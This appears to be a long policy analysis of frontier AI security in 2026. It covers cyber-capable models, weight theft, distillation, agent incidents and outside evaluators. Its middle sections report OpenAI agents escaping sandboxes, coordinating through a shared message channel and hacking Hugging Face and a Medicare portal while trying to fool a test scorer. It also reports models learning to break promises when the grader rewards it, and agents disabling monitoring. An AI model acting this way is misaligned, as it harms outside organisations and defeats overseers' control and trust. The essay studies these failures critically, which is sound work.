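The best independent evidence on how far ahead Mythos Preview was comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting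 off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

A competitor soon caught up on this kind of test. Between 28 April and 5 May, three to four weeks after Anthropic's announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks. Many of Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start over the nearest competitor was perhaps six to eight weeks.

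This didn't immediately give attackers the capability, because OpenAI was also vetting security researchers before giving them access to some of its models. But the length of the window no longer depended on Anthropic alone. If OpenAI had sold an equally capable model without safeguards, defenders would have had less than two months.

Open-weight models took longer. In July AISI and its American counterpart found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 still trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. If open-weight models kept to their usual lag of 4 to 7 months, they would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. They may have needed longer, because AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the earlier trend. By late October AISI hadn't announced an open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview. Defenders therefore probably had about half a year, and possibly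 more, before anyone could download a comparable model and run it without safeguards.

Some critics doubt that Mythos Preview was ahead of other models. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that it's "just not true" that the model finds flaws better than others do. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026) points out that open-weight models have found some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. These critics have a point about finding flaws, and Anthropic itself acknowledges that many public models can find large numbers of them. But AISI's simulation measured the ability to combine many steps into a complete attack, and Mythos Preview was clearly better at this than the other models tested at the time. If the critics are right, attackers could already find many of the same flaws in April, which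 makes quick repair more urgent but means that restricting the model gave defenders less extra time.

### When word of a flaw leaks early

Defenders who find a flaw first may still have to hurry. The software industry conventionally keeps a flaw private for up to 90 days while the maintainers repair it, and for around 45 days after an early patch so that users can install the patch. A leak can reduce this time to days or hours. Even a rumour about where a flaw lies helps an attacker whose model can search the code, and a published patch reveals the exact location.

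One developer can't prevent such leaks alone. Researchers can also find flaws with other companies' models, and Anthropic can't control how discreetly they report them. The Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP warned in a joint report that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, CyberScoop reported in June. Each repair makes the software safer, but the number of known, unrepaired flaws can grow for a while, and someone has to keep each of them secret.

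### Who gets access, and who profits

A restricted release lets a private company decide who can use the best tool for defence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The first partners were mostly large American companies that already had strong security teams. A small hospital or a town's water company had no realistic chance of joining, though it may have needed the help more.

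Anthropic replies that it chose organisations whose software many others depend on. It estimates that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, even if the hospital never uses the model. This is a good reason to start with big suppliers, but it doesn't help with software the hospital wrote itself or configured badly. Anthropic accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need access to such tools. The programmer Simon Willison, who wasn't among the trusted partners, still called giving them extra time "a reasonable trade-off".

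Some critics object that Anthropic gained publicity and customers from its own warnings. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that the company withheld the details needed to check its claims. flyingpenguin advised companies not to pay a premium for Mythos until someone had independently verified its abilities. Once partners had used up their free credits, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic now charges about two-thirds less for Mythos 5.2, at $8 and $40.

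The repairs are just as real if the company gains commercially, and the gain makes it easier for one company to take the precaution without waiting for its competitors. Anthropic also gave up about two months of general sales of its best model. But a company that profits from a frightening announcement has a reason to exaggerate, so outside checks matter. Anthropic keeps the details of unrepaired flaws secret to protect users. It does publish a digital fingerprint of each report, which outsiders can compare with the full text once it comes out. A match proves that Anthropic recorded the flaw before it published the details, but not that other models would have missed it.

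## Protecting model weights from theft

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can run and retrain the model as freely as an open-weight one, which defeats the developer's refusals, classifiers and access rules. Theft also ends the developer's lead. If a hostile group had copied Mythos Preview in April 2026, it would have had the model at the same time as the defenders in Project Glasswing.

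Stealing a model is far cheaper than training one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million, and Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, a thief who has the weights also needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure that the weights fit into). RAND estimates that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. It adds that the architecture is hard to keep secret and that the thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

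Weights are easier to guard than a company's other secrets. They take up terabytes, so a company has a chance of noticing when someone copies them. Most users of a model never need to read its weights, so they can work through an interface that doesn't allow copying. But a company can't undo a leak. RAND counts one or arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

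### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers have already used against real systems. It estimated which attackers could carry out each one and defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker a developer at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
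| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable hacking organisations, mainly state agencies |
| 5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

Good software alone isn't enough for the higher levels. RAND's list of 38 attack methods includes bribery, extortion, getting an accomplice hired, eavesdropping and armed break-ins. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the 38 are probably beyond the first three kinds of attacker but feasible for states.

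The experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed more about states, so levels 4 and 5 are less certain. RAND thinks its estimates may be too low, because most advanced operations by states never become public. Several American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches, and a company that sells access to its model over the internet can't isolate it the way an agency can isolate a secret archive.

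### What developers have promised

Outsiders mostly have to guess which level a company has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says this information isn't public and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. In July 2026 RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" measures like those at the lower levels, which suggests RAND didn't know either.

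Anthropic bases its security requirements on what its models can do. Its ongoing promise to maintain the ASL-3 protections against known biological and chemical weapons covers security controls as well as classifiers. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. It argued that the danger from these weapons requires many people to have an unprotected model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. It also argued that few employees would be able to steal the weights.

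This argument is weak because a single thief can post the weights online and give everyone an unprotected model. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and RAND's security level 3 includes protection against them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security of roughly level 4 across the industry once models pass either of two higher thresholds. The first is the ability to replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons. The second is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is the probable cause.

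Anthropic doesn't promise to reach level 4 on its own at either threshold. For new weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. For automated research, it promises to pursue ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development, and use AI to help search those logs for threats. These steps could uncover a thief inside the company, but they are much less than a commitment to withstand attacks by a state. The gap may matter soon, since Anthropic already thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

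Even the recommended security level, level 4, may be too low for automated research. Anthropic wants developers to show that theft wouldn't help any group cause a catastrophe, including groups backed by the most powerful states. But level 4 by definition doesn't stop those states' top-priority operations, and stopping them would take level 5.

A developer can't reach security level 5 (SL5) at short notice. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* focuses on steps that companies must plan years ahead, such as building secure facilities and buying suitable hardware. A developer that waits to start until its competitors agree will probably finish too late.

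Companies also have a commercial reason to protect weights that are expensive to produce, so basic security is one of the easier precautions to take alone. But that commercial reason may not justify the cost of resisting a government. RAND cites the FBI director's suggestion that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on hacking. A company that tries to resist such attackers may slow its own researchers or have to delay training until its defences are ready.

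### What one secure developer achieves

Suppose that two developers have equally capable models and that a thief makes one attempt on each. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the two are independent, the thief gets at least one model with this probability:

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%

If one developer improves its security enough to lower its own chance of theft to 5%, the total chance falls by 17.5 percentage points, to 33.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.7). If both do so, it falls to 9.75%. So far, theft works like the accidents in the first section, where each developer could remove its own share of the risk.

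But a thief who wants only one model, and who can tell which developer is more secure, will make both attempts on the other one. If the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the thief again has a 51% chance of success, and the secure developer has protected its own business without making the public any safer. The second attempt will probably be less likely to succeed, because the defences that stopped the first may stop it too, and the target may now be alert. If its chance of success is 15%, the thief's overall chance is 40.5%, so the secure developer has still lowered the risk by 10.5 percentage points.

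The result changes again if the secure developer is well ahead and only its model has some dangerous capability. The thief can't get this capability from the other developer, so both attempts go to the leader. The thief then has a 51% chance of success if the leader's security is weak and a 9.75% chance if it is strong, whatever the other developer does.

| Situation | Neither secure | One secure | Both secure |
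|---|---|---|---|
| Equal models, one attempt on each | 51% | 33.5% | 9.75% |
| Equal models, both attempts on the easier target | 51% | 51% | 9.75% |
| One developer well ahead, both attempts on it | 51% | 9.75% (if the leader is secure) | 9.75% |

The leader's security only has this effect until a careless competitor catches up or someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. Suppose the leader faces a 30% chance of theft over a year, but a comparable open-weight model appears after six months. The chance of a theft before that model appears is about 16%, and cutting the yearly chance to 5% lowers this to about 2.5%. The developer also has to protect each new model from the day it exists, which may be well before its release.

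Some thieves can't choose between companies. An employee who decides to sell model weights usually has access to only one developer's, and an opportunist who comes across a badly configured server takes whatever is on it. One developer's security against such people reduces the total risk even when several developers have equally good models. A state's intelligence service can compare targets and wait for one to make a mistake, so one developer's security helps a lot against it if that developer is ahead, but may help very little if a less secure company has an equally good model.

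### Competitors under a shared safety regime

How much security a developer needs depends partly on which potential attackers are bound by an agreement. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. It says companies in the regime wouldn't need to defend their weights against each other.

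Anthropic doesn't explain its reasoning, but presumably a member that stole a model would have to apply the agreed safeguards to it too, so the theft would hurt the victim's business without making a catastrophe much more likely. If so, an agreement could replace some expensive security. For instance, if the countries with the best hackers joined, the remaining attackers might be weak enough for level 3 to stop them.

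A developer that relied on such a regime would be taking a considerable risk. A member might cheat, or leave and keep its copy of the model. A member might also have poor security, so that an outsider could steal the model from it. Companies would still guard their weights from competitors for commercial reasons. No such regime exists yet, so for now a developer has to treat its competitors as possible thieves.

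### Two incidents in October 2026

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup only months old, disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents entered through other companies' software for sales, human resources and IT. The agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral worked under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, but Anthropic says Cathedral didn't disclose all of its testing and overstated what the findings mean for national security.

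Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached a limited set of systems, but said they never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it cut off access the same day. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and had given up. If that is right, displacement can also happen inside a single company, as attackers move from its well-defended systems to weaker ones bought from suppliers.

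The intrusion is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, and a spy would have gone further. Salary records could help a spy choose an employee to bribe, and messages about advanced models could reveal what is worth stealing. Anthropic lists central control of outside software as one of the precautions against opportunistic theft required at its lowest threshold. However, it may apply stricter rules to the systems that hold the weights.

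The speed of the attack also matters for RAND's levels, which rank attackers by skill and resources. If a small startup's agents can do in half a day what once took a larger team, attackers move up the scale, and a company that doesn't improve its defenses will gradually become less secure. An unnamed American official made a similar point about states, telling the *Washington Post* that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind.

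The second incident involved an insider. On 30 September OpenAI found a recording device hidden behind a television in a conference room (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October on a charge of intercepting or trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint gives no purpose for the recordings.

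A recording device can capture know-how, though not terabytes of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some methods for improving AI systems can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A thief who learns such a method still needs chips, data and time to train a model, so this kind of theft shortens a developer's lead instead of ending it at once. It is also harder to prevent than theft of weights, because researchers have to discuss their methods to do their work.

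### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. RAND lists distillation among the ways to attack a model, but a company can't keep its model's outputs secret as it can the weights, because it sells them.

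In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and censored replies to politically sensitive questions |
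| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use and coordination of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers, who spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Each fraudulent account averaged only about 700 exchanges, and a single request could look harmless. Anthropic noticed the campaigns when tens of thousands of similar requests arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

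These figures come from Anthropic, which attributed the campaigns with "high confidence" using internet addresses and account data. In some cases other companies had seen the same activity, but Anthropic's announcement contains no data that outsiders could check. Some critics called the accusation hypocritical, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. Anthropic also has a political interest, since it supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and argues that distillation makes these restrictions look less effective than they are.

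The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the three companies learned, because a few well-chosen examples can teach a model more than many routine ones. DeepSeek's requests included prompts that made Claude write out its reasoning step by step. Anthropic says the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but doesn't estimate how far behind they would otherwise be. The measured lag of open-weight models already reflects any gains from distillation.

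Distillation matters for safety because the copy probably won't have the original's safeguards. If the copy's developer publishes its weights, anyone can use the copied abilities. Better security for Claude's weights would not prevent this.

One developer can make distillation harder by checking who opens accounts and looking for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic has done both, and is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. But the resellers that offer access to Claude also offer other companies' models, so a distiller that loses access to Claude can switch to a model of similar ability. Anthropic therefore shares what it finds with other developers and cloud providers, and says no company can solve the problem alone.

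A leading developer has more influence over distillation because distillers seem to want the best model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. So a leader can slow distillers down by keeping them away from its newest model, even if its competitors do nothing. The most thorough way to do this is to limit who can use the model at all, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but this means giving up sales.

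## Keeping a developer's own AI agents from causing harm

Refusals, early access for defenders and secure weights all guard against people who want to do harm. But an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, can harm outsiders without anybody asking it to. OpenAI's agents did so at least twice in June and July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a known software flaw and has to use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which should have cut them off from the internet and from each other.

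Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, a shared service for installing software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the records with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used Artifactory to send over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

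METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, so they broke into another company to look for a way to fool the scorer. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented this check.

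OpenAI describes the motive more simply, saying the agents were cheating by finding the solutions online. METR's account is more detailed, but METR left much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score, and the harm to Hugging Face was a side effect.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also misused an account at a second company, which OpenAI doesn't name, and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Nobody was hurt, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, calls the economic damage minimal. But he thinks that more capable agents that were equally misaligned could have caused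 a catastrophe, and worries that such agents could exist within 6 to 12 months.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack:

- In late May an internal team noticed agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and hacking tests resumed two days later.

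Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, assigned to research medical spending, first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

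The damage was slight, but this case is in one way more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. The Medicare agent hacked while doing an ordinary research task, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were already doing a hacking task, ExploitGym, and hacked the wrong target.

### Each developer's share of the risk

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone having chosen the model for that purpose. If OpenAI had kept its agents under control, the attack wouldn't have happened, because there was no attacker to switch to another company's model. Harm by a developer's own agents is therefore additive, like the accidents in the total-risk formula, and each developer can remove its own share.

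Suppose three developers each run a million agents a year, and one agent in 100,000 harms an outsider. That makes 30 incidents a year. If one developer makes its agents a hundred times safer, the total falls to about 20. If half of its work then moves to the other two developers because its agents have become slower or more expensive, the total is about 25. The move would cancel the benefit only if the agents that took over the work were about twice as dangerous as the careful developer's agents used to be.

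Even this partial loss doesn't apply to agents that a developer runs for its own training and testing, because they have no customers who might leave. Both of OpenAI's incidents involved agents of this kind.

When one developer keeps its own agents from causing harm, the risk from other developers' agents remains. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A failure at any one company could be severe enough to affect everyone, however careful the others are.

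Anthropic's scaling policy recommends that every frontier developer make a strong case that its AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard whatever its competitors do, although it makes no such promise about the strictest security for model weights. It says it can't guarantee that it will meet the sabotage standard, because future models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

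### Models that learn to please their grader

Supervision can stop a misbehaving agent, but training affects how often the agent tries to misbehave. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

OpenAI traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often an automatic program, scores a model's attempts, and behaviour that scores well becomes more common. In one training task, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time. The site had no function for this, so the agent gave itself administrator rights and used them to change the time, and the grader rewarded it. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the research model.

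A model trained like this might learn a few specific tricks, or it might learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. The second is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the model behaves just like one that tries to do what the developer intends.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model puts its grader before its user, by changing what the model believes about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain coding style while users prefer the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy then tends to write in the style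 it thinks the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader first.

The tests covered four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later stages sided more strongly with the grader, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the model's choices changed much less during training.

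Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. Before the test, one copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

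| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty had come to depend on what it expected the grader to reward. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early model did. This dependence is a problem if the developer's grader is flawed or nobody is grading. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

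Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research had trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that it could pass by tampering with the tests. On one coding-style choice, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the trained one. The same comparison for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed a rise from 2 to 15 points.

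The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run of one model and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was small or uncertain. The versions tested also hadn't had the safety training that released models go through. Still, Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because developers are scaling up reinforcement learning and models are getting better at recognising their situation.

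### Correcting it in one's own training

A developer controls its own training, so it doesn't need anyone's agreement to remove impossible tasks, repair graders that reward cheating, or penalise agents for exceeding their permitted limits. OpenAI says that it has fixed the vast majority of the cheats it has observed, but that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task has a legitimate solution. After the Hugging Face incident, it promised to apply graders for safe behaviour more widely in training and to set thresholds for intervening in a training run.

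Some measures seem to take little extra effort. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. It also estimates that its current monitoring, in which automated systems check agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But incidents may not fall by the same factor, because the agents shared what they learned, so one that found a way out could let hundreds of others use it.

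Other measures require a developer to give up more. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives, which meant giving up work on a highly capable system. OpenAI also found that the longer its agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to join the message board. Training agents to give up sooner may reduce this dangerous behavior, but persistence is commercially valuable, so the developer may also lose some useful work.

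OpenAI hasn't published the total cost of its corrections, but a frontier developer can probably bear it, partly because the corrections also improve the product. Customers who ask for working code, for example, don't want an agent that tampers with the tests.

It is much less certain whether any developer can remove the underlying tendency. Højmark and colleagues warn that when a developer trains against bad behaviour, the model may learn only that this grader penalises that behaviour. One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it isn't disobedience. Højmark and colleagues say this helps but can still have unwanted effects in other situations.

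If someone finds a reliable remedy, publishing it could help every frontier developer, because they all use reinforcement learning. Knowledge of how to train safe agents is therefore close to a best-shot good.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) is an example of such sharing. OpenAI and Apollo had found signs of scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else, across frontier models. OpenAI then published an early method for reducing it. Højmark and colleagues report that this training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders, so competitors who copied the method would have copied this weakness too. Other companies also don't have to use a published remedy, and those that do must fit it to their own tasks and graders. Software fixes spread more easily. OpenAI reported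 the flaws its agents had found in Artifactory to the software's maker, and the resulting patches can protect other users.

### Liability and trust

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from these practices. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

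OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but other companies' problems didn't cause this attack, and OpenAI could have prevented it alone.

For this reason, liability should work better here than it does for biological weapons, where a developer that refuses to help an attacker may only send them elsewhere. A company that must pay for harm by its own agents can avoid paying by preventing the harm, which makes the public safer. But liability has limits. No court has decided the California case, and the damage at Hugging Face was small compared with what OpenAI can afford. No company could pay for a global catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies too little reason to prevent one.

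Lawsuits may also discourage openness. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's reports, including one disclosing that its internal agents had disabled monitoring. If companies conclude that publishing incident reports mostly helps the people suing them, they may publish less, and others will learn less from their mistakes.

Developers also have an incentive to keep their customers' trust, and the Medicare case shows how they can put that trust at risk. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't email the responsible agency until 10 September. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the notification had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and the breach has strengthened the case for it.

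Businesses that give agents access to their systems have a reason to prefer a developer whose agents stay within bounds. But they mostly judge a developer by the products they use, which have safeguards that OpenAI's internal agents lacked. A developer can therefore have a good reputation with customers while supervising its research agents poorly, at least until one of those agents breaks into someone else's computers.

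## Testing models and admitting outside evaluators

One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased internal research model from OpenAI, so outsiders had little chance to test it beforehand. Developers themselves run most evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and choose which results to publish. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outsiders examine its models and safety practices from inside the company, whether or not its competitors did the same.

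### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has employee-like access to a company. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its training process as well as its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the arrangement is meant to be permanent.

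By mid-October six METR employees had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can make them remove predefined kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what counts.

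Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The evaluators see this evidence and tell the public what they conclude from it. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting company Accenture. It has begun talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

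This goes further than the external reviews in Anthropic's scaling policy. Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers Anthropic's released models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if the marginal risk is small.

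| | External review of a Risk Report | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Comments within 30 days of receiving the report | Continuous |
| Access | The report with almost no redactions, and some follow-up questions | Internal tools, employees, and models in training |
| Publication | Anything except confidential information | Findings that Anthropic can't veto, with redactions in set categories |
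| When Anthropic has promised it | When a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks | At all times |

A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated research, so the company itself judges whether the main condition for a mandatory review is met. At least 200 employees see the full report and can object, but this check is also internal.

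### METR's first results

METR soon disagreed with Anthropic about this threshold. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. The work began a month before Amodei's promise, so Anthropic was already giving METR considerable access when he made it.

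METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other developers' models.

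A doubling driven by automated research would cross the threshold. In the Risk Report it published in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. It put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

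METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in November that the threshold seemed to have been crossed by then. Someone who read only the public report in August wouldn't have known that the judgment about the threshold was so close.

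### Better decisions inside the company

Testing makes a developer's own models safer only if the developer acts on bad results. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, testing finds such a flaw 80% of the time, and the developer repairs or withholds the model in half of those cases. Testing then lowers the chance that the developer releases a flawed model from 10% to 6%. That chance would fall to 2% if the developer always acted, and would stay at 10% if it never did, however good the tests are.

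A company can fix the vulnerabilities that outside evaluators find in its systems, whatever its competitors do. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and in October two people from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. According to METR's *Updates*, both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

Acting on a result is harder when it means stopping valuable work. For example, OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after the alarm in June. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the scaling policy decide whether to go ahead after a Risk Report. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must also approve. External reviewers and embedded evaluators can make a release embarrassing, but they can't block it.

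### Information and methods that others can use

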